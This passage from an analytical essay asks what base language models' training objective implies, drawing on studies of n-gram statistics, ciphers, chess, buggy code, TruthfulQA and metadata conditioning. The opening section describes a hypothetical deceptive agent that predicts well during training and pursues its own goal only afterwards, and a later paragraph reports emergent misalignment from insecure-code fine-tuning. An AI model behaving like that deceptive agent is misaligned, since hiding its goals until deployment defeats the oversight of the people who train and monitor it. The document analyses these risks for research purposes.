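| A general inductor | Any process that could have produced its input |
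| A deceptive agent | Its own goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world |

The first row needs its "supposing" clause because, once the model is in use, there is no training set for the prompt to belong to. This is Kokotajlo's difficulty again, applied to what the model is tracking. The third row is close to the typical-text reading, and the fourth resembles Solomonoff's predictor. The second describes an agent that might make some predictions worse so that later ones are easier. Pretraining on fixed text does not reward this, but a model could still have such a goal if it predicted accurately during training and acted on the goal only afterwards.

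Hubinger and colleagues prefer the predictor with fixed cameras, and they give a reason training might produce it. Given a good model of the world, "predict the next token" is a much simpler goal to represent than "satisfy human preferences", so a deceptive agent with a simple goal of its own has less of an advantage. But the predictor must also represent how its cameras extend to new situations, and the simplest way to do that may be to become a general inductor, or even a deceptive agent. They suggest collecting data in as simple a way as possible to reduce this risk. They expect that researchers will have to look inside a model to find out how it makes its predictions.

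Hubinger's reply works for the plumber's sentence even if nobody has defined a population of texts. Whoever types the sentence wants a sensible continuation, so the brackets are a failure.

The paper dated 2050 is a harder case. A user who wants the mathematics of 2050 can fairly say that a model which writes fiction has failed. The training story shows the flaw in the plan, which had a goal but no rationale, because nothing in the training data favours a model that predicts later mathematics. But another user might type the same heading and want the fiction, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the answer to "what do we want?" Nor can we predict what the model will write from knowing what either user wants.

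Most people want nothing in particular from the model when the prompt is twenty random tokens (prompt C), so they can drop the question of which continuation is correct. A developer might still want to be sure that the model doesn't respond with a private phone number it memorised in training. That is a clear standard for an unseen prompt, and it doesn't come from any interpretation of the loss.

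## How closely trained models follow the statistics of their data

Ordinary text stops matching the training data after only a few words. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured the length of these matches in *Infini-gram*. They built an index that can count how often a string of tokens of any length occurs in a corpus, and applied it to 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and papers. They removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the Pile's validation set. Then, at each position in documents from the validation set, they looked for the longest run of tokens leading up to that position that also occurs in the corpus.

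The median run was six tokens long (the mean was 8.1), so at at least half the positions, the last seven tokens formed a string that wasn't in the corpus. A larger corpus would match somewhat longer runs (Liu and colleagues have indexed five trillion tokens in all, though not for this measurement), but a full sentence would usually still be new, as the plumber's sentence in prompt A is.

Liu and colleagues also used the counts to make predictions. Their program finds the longest matching run and gives each token a probability in proportion to how often it followed that run in the corpus. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half at 47 percent of positions, and at more than 75 percent of those where the matching run had at least 15 tokens. A version limited to the last four tokens did so at 29 percent of positions.

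At more than half the positions, the matching run had only ever been followed by one token, so the program gave that token a probability of 1. It was right three times out of four. In the other cases, which made up at least one position in eight overall, it gave the actual token a probability of zero, so the loss was infinite.

The counts are more useful when combined with a neural network's predictions. GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 6.25 on the validation text by itself and 5.75 when Liu and colleagues averaged its predictions with those from the counts. GPT-J had already trained on the Pile, the text used for the counts, but had not learned everything the counts could add to its predictions.

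### Distance from the table of counts

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the Pythia models directly with the empirical next-token distribution, the table of counts that minimises their training loss. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile.

Izzo measured the gap between a model's prediction q and the table's p by their total variation distance:

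TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of next tokens. In the earlier example, where "a" follows the prefix three times out of four, a model that gives "a" a probability of 0.9 is at a distance of 0.15 from the table. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance can't become infinite, so a few very bad predictions don't dominate an average.

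Izzo sorted prefixes by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by how often they occur, then drew equal numbers from each group where the corpus had enough, for a total of 83,963 prefixes. Because of this sampling, percentages of the sample don't describe ordinary text. A random draw of training positions would have been of little use for this comparison, because roughly 99 percent of the prefixes would have had a single continuation. Pythia models read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, and a string of more than about 20 tokens seldom occurs twice.

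For 20 percent of the sample, the model and the table matched almost exactly, with a distance of at most 0.0056. The fit generally improved with model size and the amount of training. But even at the end of training, a second cluster of prefixes had distances close to 1. The medians below are for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| | Best-fitting tenth | Whole sample | Worst-fitting tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
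| Length of the prefix (tokens) | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Occurrences in the corpus | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy of the table's prediction (nats) | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction (nats) | 0.0007 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

The best-fitting prefixes are mostly boilerplate. One of them, a full stop followed by a blank line, "A:" and a line break, occurs 7.2 million times in the corpus, and the same token almost always follows it.

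The worst-fitting prefixes are mostly ordinary phrases that occur once or twice. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the table gives its one continuation a probability of 1. The model gave that continuation a probability of at most 0.005, and its prediction was about as uncertain as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens. Any English speaker would be similarly uncertain, because the challenges could be almost anything.

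This is a large error by the strict weighted-dataset standard. Izzo attributes most such gaps to estimation error in the table, since one occurrence is weak evidence of what usually follows a phrase. That seems right, but the table can only have estimation error if there is something beyond the dataset to estimate, as the typical-text reading assumes.

The model fits some rare prefixes fairly well for a different reason. The exact lines of a program's error report may occur only once in the training data, but thousands of similar reports have the same format, so the model can give the right continuation a moderate or high probability without having memorised it.

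### Frequent prefixes with many continuations

Scarce data can't explain every bad fit. Izzo found that even among prefixes that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model fitted the table's predictions worse when those predictions were more uncertain. The rank correlation between the table's entropy and the distance between the two predictions was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

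One example is a fragment of Java code, "@Expose" followed on the next line by "private String", which occurs 14,151 times. A variable name comes next, and it can be nearly anything. The table's entropy is 5.74 nats, equivalent to about 310 equally likely tokens, while the model's is 6.91 nats, equivalent to about 1,000. The distance between the two distributions is 0.79, which sampling noise is unlikely to explain. If a fragment had 1,000 equally likely continuations, a table built from 14,151 independent observations would typically be only about 0.1 away from the true distribution. Programmers copy one another's code, so the observations aren't independent and the noise is probably greater, but it would have to be several times greater to account for 0.79.

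Izzo tested whether the design of transformers prevents a better fit. A transformer summarises each prefix as a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and uses that list to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the model cannot produce some combinations of predictions. Izzo left out the network and fitted the lists directly to the table's predictions for the whole sample. They matched the table far better than any trained model did. The limit therefore explains little of the misfit in this sample, although the sample's roughly 84,000 prefixes are much easier to fit than the 300 billion predictions the network makes during training.

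Chance also affects a trained model's predictions, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Izzo compared models of the same size from separate training runs. On average, the smallest models, with 70 million parameters, differed more from one another than from the table. At the two larger sizes compared, the models were closer to one another than to the table, so they departed from the data in similar ways.

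A third possible cause is that short prefixes are an unusual input. During training, "private String" usually comes after many lines of the same program, which narrow down the likely names. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this effect on small networks trained on children's stories. Given a single token as the whole prefix, a normal network matched the table of what follows that token less closely than a network that could only ever use one token. Some of the misfit that Izzo found may therefore come from making a model predict without its usual context. This would also fit Izzo's finding that, among frequent and uncertain prefixes, longer ones fit better (a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance). Izzo suggests instead that longer inputs let a transformer express more kinds of prediction. The experiments don't show which explanation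 matters more.

### Where the training windows begin

Developers train a network on only some of the prefixes in the corpus. For Pythia, they cut the corpus into windows of 2,049 tokens, and the network predicted each token from the earlier ones in its window. The network trained on a phrase without its preceding text only if a window happened to begin with that phrase.

The loss used in training therefore has a different minimum from the one described so far. The best prediction for a phrase by itself depends only on what followed it at the start of a window. Izzo built a second table from those positions. The models were closer to the table for the whole corpus than to this second table, by both mean and median distance, although one would expect the opposite from the training loss.

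Some of this is sampling noise, because the second table is built from about 1/2,049 as many occurrences. To remove that difference, Izzo made two more tables about the size of the second, from positions one token and 1,024 tokens after the start of each window. The models fitted all three about equally well, so they evidently treated a phrase the same way wherever the cut fell. The method can detect an effect of the cut when there is one. After 1,000 training steps on only two batches of text, a model fitted the starts of the windows much better than positions even one token later.

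Kokotajlo's fourth wording replaces the dataset D with D′, the text that the model saw, to stay closer to what happened in training. By the same reasoning, D′ should also exclude phrases that the model saw only in the middle of a window, since the model was never trained to predict from those phrases alone. The resulting wording would describe the selection process accurately but would be a poor guide to the models' predictions, which fit the wider corpus at least as well.

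The experiment doesn't show whether D or D′ is the better description, because all the text in Izzo's tables came from the training corpus. A direct test would compare counts of continuations in the documents the model processed with counts in documents that a developer had prepared but never used.

The Pythia models are also small by current standards. The two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, started training with incorrectly specified initial weights, which makes trends at the top of the size range less reliable. Izzo looked only at prefixes that occur in the training data, because the table is undefined for any others.

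### Simple rules for new text

Nguyen's main experiment tested two networks on text they had not seen in training. One had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. For each prediction, Nguyen looked for a simple rule based on the last seven tokens that gave a similar result. Each of the 378 possible rules forms a pattern by keeping each token, leaving it out, or replacing it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule's prediction is based on what followed that pattern in the training data.

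In one of the stories, the network gave "play" the highest probability after "Roxy loved to", although the next word was "climb". The closest rule, which used a full stop, a wildcard and "loved to", also predicted "play". The network's prediction therefore matches what children in these stories generally love to do, whichever child is named.

| How the rule was chosen | Same top token as the network, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
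|---|---|---|
| Closest of 378 rules, chosen for each prediction | 79% | 68% |
| Longest matching run of up to seven tokens | 57% | 44% |

For the first row, Nguyen chose each rule to match a prediction the network had already made, and a large set of rules will often contain one that happens to agree. The second row uses a single rule fixed in advance, so it is the fairer test of whether a network just looks things up. A rule that agrees with the network on the top token can also differ greatly from it on other tokens. Even the closest rules were at an average distance of 0.27 from the network's predictions on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. Nguyen says that the rules describe predictions without explaining them.

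Nguyen also trained the smaller network five times on the same stories in different orders. When the five runs gave similar predictions for a prefix, one of the rules usually fitted them well, even if the prefix was rare, but no rule could fit all five runs when they disagreed. So how often a prefix occurs only partly indicates how predictable the network will be.

A network that gets too close to the minimum of its training loss can become worse at predicting new text. Nguyen trained a network of 1.4 billion parameters on TinyStories for ten passes. After a while its loss on new stories was rising, but its loss on the training stories was still falling, so by the strict weighted-dataset standard it was improving throughout. When Nguyen limited the same network to the last two to seven tokens of each prefix, its loss eventually rose on both the training stories and the new ones. Nguyen interprets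 this as the network memorising whole prefixes and losing the statistics about shorter runs of text that it needs when a prefix is new.

### Sources and facts that come up too seldom

Networks also depart from the table when a source makes up a small part of the mixture. The best prediction, given by the reweighting formula, changes smoothly as the sources' weights change, but *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in what real networks learn. It finds that a network learns hardly any of a source's facts when the source's share of training is below a threshold. Network size has a similar threshold, and the two thresholds are related by a power law.

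A limit on what a network can store would produce such a threshold. Suppose that learning a fact lowers the loss by 5 nats each time the fact comes up. Learning a fact that comes up once in a million positions then lowers the average loss by five millionths of a nat, a hundred times more than learning one that comes up once in a hundred million. A network with limited capacity does best to learn the more frequent facts and leave out the rarer ones. If the facts in a small source are all about equally frequent, a modest increase in the source's weight can make nearly all of them frequent enough to be learned at once.

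The weights in Kokotajlo's third wording are therefore less informative than they look. Two mixtures with almost the same weights and almost the same best predictions could produce networks that differ a lot in what they have learned about one source.

Other facts are scarce because hardly anyone has written about them. A private person's birthday may appear on the web only once, in an obituary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit on a base model's errors about such facts from the share of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data, ignoring those with "I don't know" as the response. The derivation builds on Alan Turing's method, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the fraction of the sample that consists of things seen only once.

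For example, suppose the training data mention birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these mentions are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Turing's method estimates that about 20 percent of further mentions would be about somebody new. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, would assign about that much probability to birthdays missing from its training data. Because the model has no source for these dates, almost all of that 20 percent goes to false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that if no single fact is too probable, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is close to the share of facts that occur once in the training data, even if those data contain no errors.

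A model that followed only the table of counts would state only the birthdays it had read. In this case the strict weighted-dataset objective gives the more truthful model, while the typical-text objective rewards a model for inventing birthdays at a realistic rate. Going beyond the table helped the Pythia model with "some pretty serious challenges", which has many acceptable continuations, but a person has only one correct birthday.

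The 2023 result gives no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the details of published books and articles. Models have made many errors about publications, so those must have other causes. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the pretraining data. Its own tests found that models respond to made-up concepts much as they respond to rare ones.

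### Ciphers, and what reasoning changed

The best-known evidence that training statistics affect tasks unrelated to prediction comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on decoding shift ciphers. These ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so the decoding procedure is the same whether or not the message is a likely sentence. But with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was improbable.

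Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer can produce the message, so the probability of the message given any other answer should be zero, and each answer's own probability should be irrelevant. If a network estimates the first probability imprecisely, several answers remain possible, and the second favours the most ordinary one. In one test, the correct answer contained the statement that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

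McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested all 25 possible alphabet shifts in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the journal version of the study. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the web, and under 3 percent for each of the others. Given a message about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so not every model of the time had this weakness.

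These results support all three readings of the objective about equally. As McCoy and colleagues point out, any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sequence of words is. The models had also been trained further after pretraining, and the analysis left that further training out. The cipher results do show that success on the common version of a task is weak evidence about performance on an unusual version, even if the same procedure solves both.

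*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts with standard prompts but averaged 32 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a September 2024 model with additional training to reason before answering, and found that it decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable.

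The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 percent), though it used far more tokens for the second letters. The gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. These scores are for models that are now at least two years old, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can decode.

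### What this means for the plumber's sentence

A program that relied on the longest matching run would probably find something like "and by Thursday" in the corpus and continue prompt A with whatever came next there, most likely "morning" or "night". The result would be good English but unrelated to the ladder. Nguyen's rules would do little better, because they can use only the last seven tokens and "ladder" comes before those. A model that continues with "he had fallen off it" has to combine what the data contain about ladders, accidents and sentences of this form, from documents that share none of the prompt's phrasing.

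Most prompts in a base model's ordinary use are like A, and the strict weighted-dataset reading makes no prediction for them. Where it does make predictions, they are accurate for boilerplate that occurs thousands of times in the training data and wrong for phrases that occur once. The looser reading, based on a fresh crawl, fits those rare phrases much better because it predicts that a model will spread probability over many continuations, not just the one in the training data.

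## Whether models continue a prompt as its likely author would

The typical-text reading also predicts the quality of a continuation. If a prompt looks like a poor writer's work, a poor continuation is more probable, and a model that meets the objective will produce one even if it could write a better one.

A model could also do badly on an unusual prompt just because the prompt is unlike its training data. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can add a hint that the author is more capable and see whether the model shows an ability it wasn't showing before. The hint should improve the output if the model had inferred a weak author, but help little if the model can't handle the prompt.

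### Chess after random moves

Chess suits this test because results against a fixed opponent measure how well a model plays. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to play legal and fairly sensible chess. In a sample of 100 of their games, every game differed from all the training games by the twentieth move, so most of their later moves responded to unseen prompts.

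Karvonen then tested whether the networks' internal activations contained an estimate of the players' strength. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on those activations to separate players rated below 1,550 on chess's Elo scale from players rated above 2,050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 percent of the time on an untrained network of the same design. The models were given only moves, so they must have learned during training to estimate strength from the moves. This estimate helps with prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

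To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by stronger players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weaker players. The difference is a "skill vector", which can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal numbers while it plays. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1,300. Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

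| Model and start of the game | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random moves lowered the larger model's win rate by 52.9 percentage points, and the skill vector restored half of that drop (26.5 points). It restored slightly less than half of the smaller model's drop. Lopsided positions alone wouldn't explain the drop, because random moves should favour the model about as often as its opponent, which would pull the win rate towards 50 percent.

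Karvonen suggests that the models treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and continued to play accordingly. The probe supports this, classifying 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe was trained on ordinary human games and had only two labels, so it had to assign one of them even to a game that fit neither.

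The win rates are better evidence. The same vector raised the larger model's win rate by only 2.7 points from a normal start, so it helps most where the model had reason to infer that the players were weak, rather than improving play everywhere by a similar amount. Karvonen also points out that the average rating in the training games was 1,690, higher than the models can reach, so they have little unused skill in games with a normal start.

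The vector may have failed to restore the other half because the positions were unfamiliar, or because the vector is a crude tool. One test would be to start the model from positions that strong players reached in games with a shuffled back row. Those positions are also unlike the training data, but nothing about them suggests weak play.

### Code after buggy code

OpenAI's researchers had reported a similar effect in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The paper introduced Codex, a family of GPT models trained further on public code from GitHub, still by next-token prediction. The researchers expected Codex to complete confused code with confused code, whether or not it could write better. In their test, some prompts contained examples with subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character, and others contained good code.

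Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt were buggy than when they were good. This gap grew with the size of the model, and telling Codex to write correct code narrowed it only a little. Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than with good ones. The typical-text reading predicts this too, because a function with nothing above it could be by any programmer on GitHub.

The researchers considered whether buggy prompts were too unusual for the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen kinds of bugs that are common there. The gap also didn't shrink as models grew, as it should have if unfamiliarity were the cause, since larger models generally handle unusual input better.

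*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) appears to show a more extreme form of the same effect. It tested four models of 350 million to 6 billion parameters on completing partly written programs. The models solved 41.1 to 54.9 percent of the problems when the starting code was clean, but only 0.5 to 3.1 percent when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no starting code at all, solving 3.9 to 9.3 percent.

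But the paper's own conjecture is that models miss the small change and continue the usual pattern. Suppose a program that adds up prices should start the total at 0, and someone changes the 0 to a 1. A model that misses the change will write code that adds the prices correctly, and the program will return a total that is one too high. That code is what a good programmer would have written after the original line, so the model has failed to react to the evidence in the changed line rather than inferred a bad author.

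A low pass rate therefore doesn't show that a model is imitating a careless programmer. The Codex test is more informative because the model can write a correct new function whatever is wrong with the examples above it. The models in both papers are fairly small and date from before 2024, and developers now train coding assistants heavily to produce code that works, so neither result is much evidence about how those assistants behave.

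### Popular misconceptions

If the likely author of an answer believes something false, the best prediction is an answer that states the false belief. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers with a high probability under the training distribution. It contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck.

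The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions, while a human participant gave true answers to 94 percent. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could have produced part of this trend. They wrote 437 of them by trying candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. They ran several checks:

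- The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although the filtering had not used them.
- When one to three words of a question were different, so that it became ordinary trivia, larger models did better.
- Paraphrasing the questions changed the scores little.

These checks make it unlikely that odd wording caused most of the errors. They don't show that the models inferred an author, since a model that repeated the most common claim about the topic on the web would give many of the same answers. Results with different prompts hint at what source inference added. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. Only 21 percent were both with the best prompt. The prompt seems to have made the answers more noncommittal rather than better informed.

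*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) argues more directly for source inference. It proposes that truthful writers share features, as do untruthful ones, and that a model learns to represent the two groups as personas. A probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model generated it. Fine-tuning on one set of facts also made a model more truthful on topics outside that set, which is hard to explain if the model had stored each claim separately. However, the probe might partly be detecting question difficulty, and fine-tuning might teach caution instead of a persona.

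The downward trend with size did not last. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families. Across eight Pythia models, truthfulness scores fell as scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose (correlation −0.989). Among larger models from other families, such as Llama and Falcon, the two scores rose together. Amin puts the turning point for Pythia at about 3.5 billion parameters (interval 2.9 to 13.4 billion) and reports that it varies from 0.12 to 7 billion in other families.

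Correlations between benchmark scores are not enough to support Amin's broader theory, which borrows from the physics of phase transitions. Some model families contributed only three or four models. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also does not fit well with a turning point this low, although Lin and colleagues mainly scored generated answers. Newer models might have done better partly because the questions and answers had been on the web since 2021.

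The typical-text reading is compatible with either trend. A better predictor might learn more of the superstitions that people repeat. It might also learn that a question like "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" mostly appears on pages where the answer is no. Truthfulness scores are therefore a poor test of the reading unless someone first establishes where such questions appear and what answers follow them.

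### Telling a model where a text comes from

In the chess and code studies, models had to infer the author from the text, but developers can also supply the source directly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. The loss covered only the document, so the model was not trained to predict the name. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50 percent more text.

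Gao and colleagues then steered the model by putting the address of a real site before test questions, either 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Site named before the question | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
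|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model scored between 4.0 and 7.3 points higher on all four tests when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site than when it began with that of the imageboard 4chan. Its weights were the same throughout, and a short address is unlikely to make a question much easier or harder to read, so the difference fits the idea that the model was answering as the named source would. The effect is modest, though, since the model still answered two-thirds of the easy science questions correctly with 4chan's address in front.

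They also invented a suitable address for each of ten tests, such as a quiz site for science questions. The addresses raised the model's average from 56.7 to 57.2, and an ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8. Each test used 1,000 questions, so a gain of half a point could be partly due to chance. If the gain is real, the model can use the name of a site that never existed, presumably because the words in the name are familiar from other sites.

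An ordinary model probably gains so little from an address in the prompt because web pages seldom begin with their own address. As Hubinger and colleagues warned, this makes the address weak evidence of the source. Both models still generated less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, and the reduction was larger for the model trained with addresses.

The benefit to training doesn't depend on what the labels mean. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. Evidently, the labels only had to mark which documents belonged together. The researchers suggest that this grouping may help the model give more weight to useful sources or organise what it learns, but they haven't established the mechanism.

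Labels can also reduce a model's need to infer the source from the text. Gao and colleagues trained one model with addresses throughout, and it averaged 50.3 when tested without them, 5.4 points below the ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this using text generated from artificial grammars, with labels that could reveal the grammars' hidden features. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without labels at inferring those features from short prompts, but about as good with longer prompts.

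Both kinds of model have the same best prediction for an unlabelled prompt. How close a network comes to that prediction depends on how often it had to infer the source from a few words during training.

### A consistency test for Bayesian inference

The theory of inference over sources says that a model should update its beliefs about the source by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models do this with a requirement called the martingale property. It applies to exchangeable data, which are data whose order carries no information, such as the results of tossing one coin. After seeing n results, a model with the property satisfies

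P(result n + 1 is z | first n results) = P(result n + k is z | first n results)

for every k. If the model has learned nothing new about the coin, it has no reason to expect the hundredth toss to differ from the next one.

Suppose that a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10, and that before the first toss every possible bias seemed equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3, on toss 11. For toss 12, we have to average over what toss 11 might be. Heads would raise the probability to 9/13 and tails would lower it to 8/13, so the average is

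2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

Another model might also give heads a probability of 2/3 on toss 11, but then move to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails. Its prediction for toss 12 is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.60, or 0.70. The probability of heads has risen even though the only added data is a toss the model generated itself. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. Their example is a drug trial in which a company uses a model to fill in results for patients it hasn't yet observed. Without the martingale property, the prediction for a patient could depend on whether the model fills in that patient first or last.

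The study tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models by showing them a run of data, having them generate more, and comparing the results with those from a standard Bayesian model. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. More failed when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in ordinary words.

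Small errors accumulate over a long run. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22 percent chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63 percent chance in 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by concentrating on short runs and removing outliers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions, which may be why they did worse on the coin tosses than the largest GPT-3. The failures on short runs of bell-curve data are harder to explain in these ways, since Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 failed there too.

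Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their results count against the claim that these models treat such data as independent draws from one unknown distribution and update correctly, but the typical-text reading doesn't require that claim. A row of 0s and 1s on a web page might record coin tosses, but it might also be somebody's attempt to look random, or computer code. Order matters in the last two cases, and a perfect predictor of web text would have to allow for them, so it could be fully Bayesian about its sources and still fail the test. The same is true of the hidden Markov models in the theory of Xie and colleagues, whose hidden state changes from one token to the next.

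Falck and colleagues acknowledge that their small synthetic datasets differ from ordinary language tasks. A more direct test of the typical-text reading would compare a model's predictions with how such rows of digits continue in its training data.

### Different answers from neighbouring checkpoints

Following one model through training gives stronger evidence against steady inference. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3 and another open model. They used only checkpoints from general pretraining, when the data came in random order from one mixture, so the best prediction for any prompt was the same at every checkpoint.

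In one test, a prompt consists of about a hundred questions and answers that give unremarkable facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog. The model then has to say who is speaking and answer further questions as that person. After two trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 named Hitler about 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20 and 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints.

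The formula for averaging over sources implies that a model that assigns 90 percent probability to one speaker should use the information it has learned about him in its next answer. At some checkpoints, this model could name the speaker but evidently didn't use that information to continue as he would.

In other prompts, a superficial pattern conflicts with the task. In one, the first three addition and subtraction problems have the correct answers 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth is 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence writes 4, and one that does the subtraction writes 8. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Scores also rose and fell on a test in which models judge surprising truths and common misconceptions after a series of obvious claims.

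Wen and colleagues found sudden changes in the probabilities as well as in the top answer. This counts against explaining the jumps as slight shifts between two almost equally likely continuations. The loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, and a single further training step barely changed the answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them. They suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which prevails. They describe this as a way of thinking about the results, and it needs further testing.

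Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This may happen because the code suggests an author who is careless or malicious in general. When Wen and colleagues gave the same insecure code to many checkpoints, some became more inclined to choose harmful answers and others slightly less, so the link between bad code and a bad author isn't stable across checkpoints.

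Larger models followed the superficial patterns less often, so inference about the source may become more reliable with size. But Wen and colleagues saw the same swings in larger models on harder tasks. As in Xie and colleagues' experiments, models with nearly equal losses could answer unusual prompts differently.

### AI-written text and later dates

The looser weighted-dataset reading, based on a fresh crawl, makes the same predictions about weak chess players and trivia sites as the typical-text reading. To distinguish these two readings from plain prediction, researchers need prompts for which the text in use differs from the text the developer collected.

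How a model continues a prompt can depend on when its training text was collected, because newer crawls contain more AI-written text. Suppose an old crawl has 1,000 documents containing the line "Write a poem that doesn't rhyme." Of these, 990 are worksheets that go on to another exercise, and 10 go on to a poem. A model that predicts typical text should continue with an exercise. If a later crawl adds 3,000 chatbot transcripts in which a poem follows, the chance of a poem rises from 1 percent to about 75 percent. A model trained on the later crawl would then usually write a poem, as an assistant would, even without being trained as an assistant.

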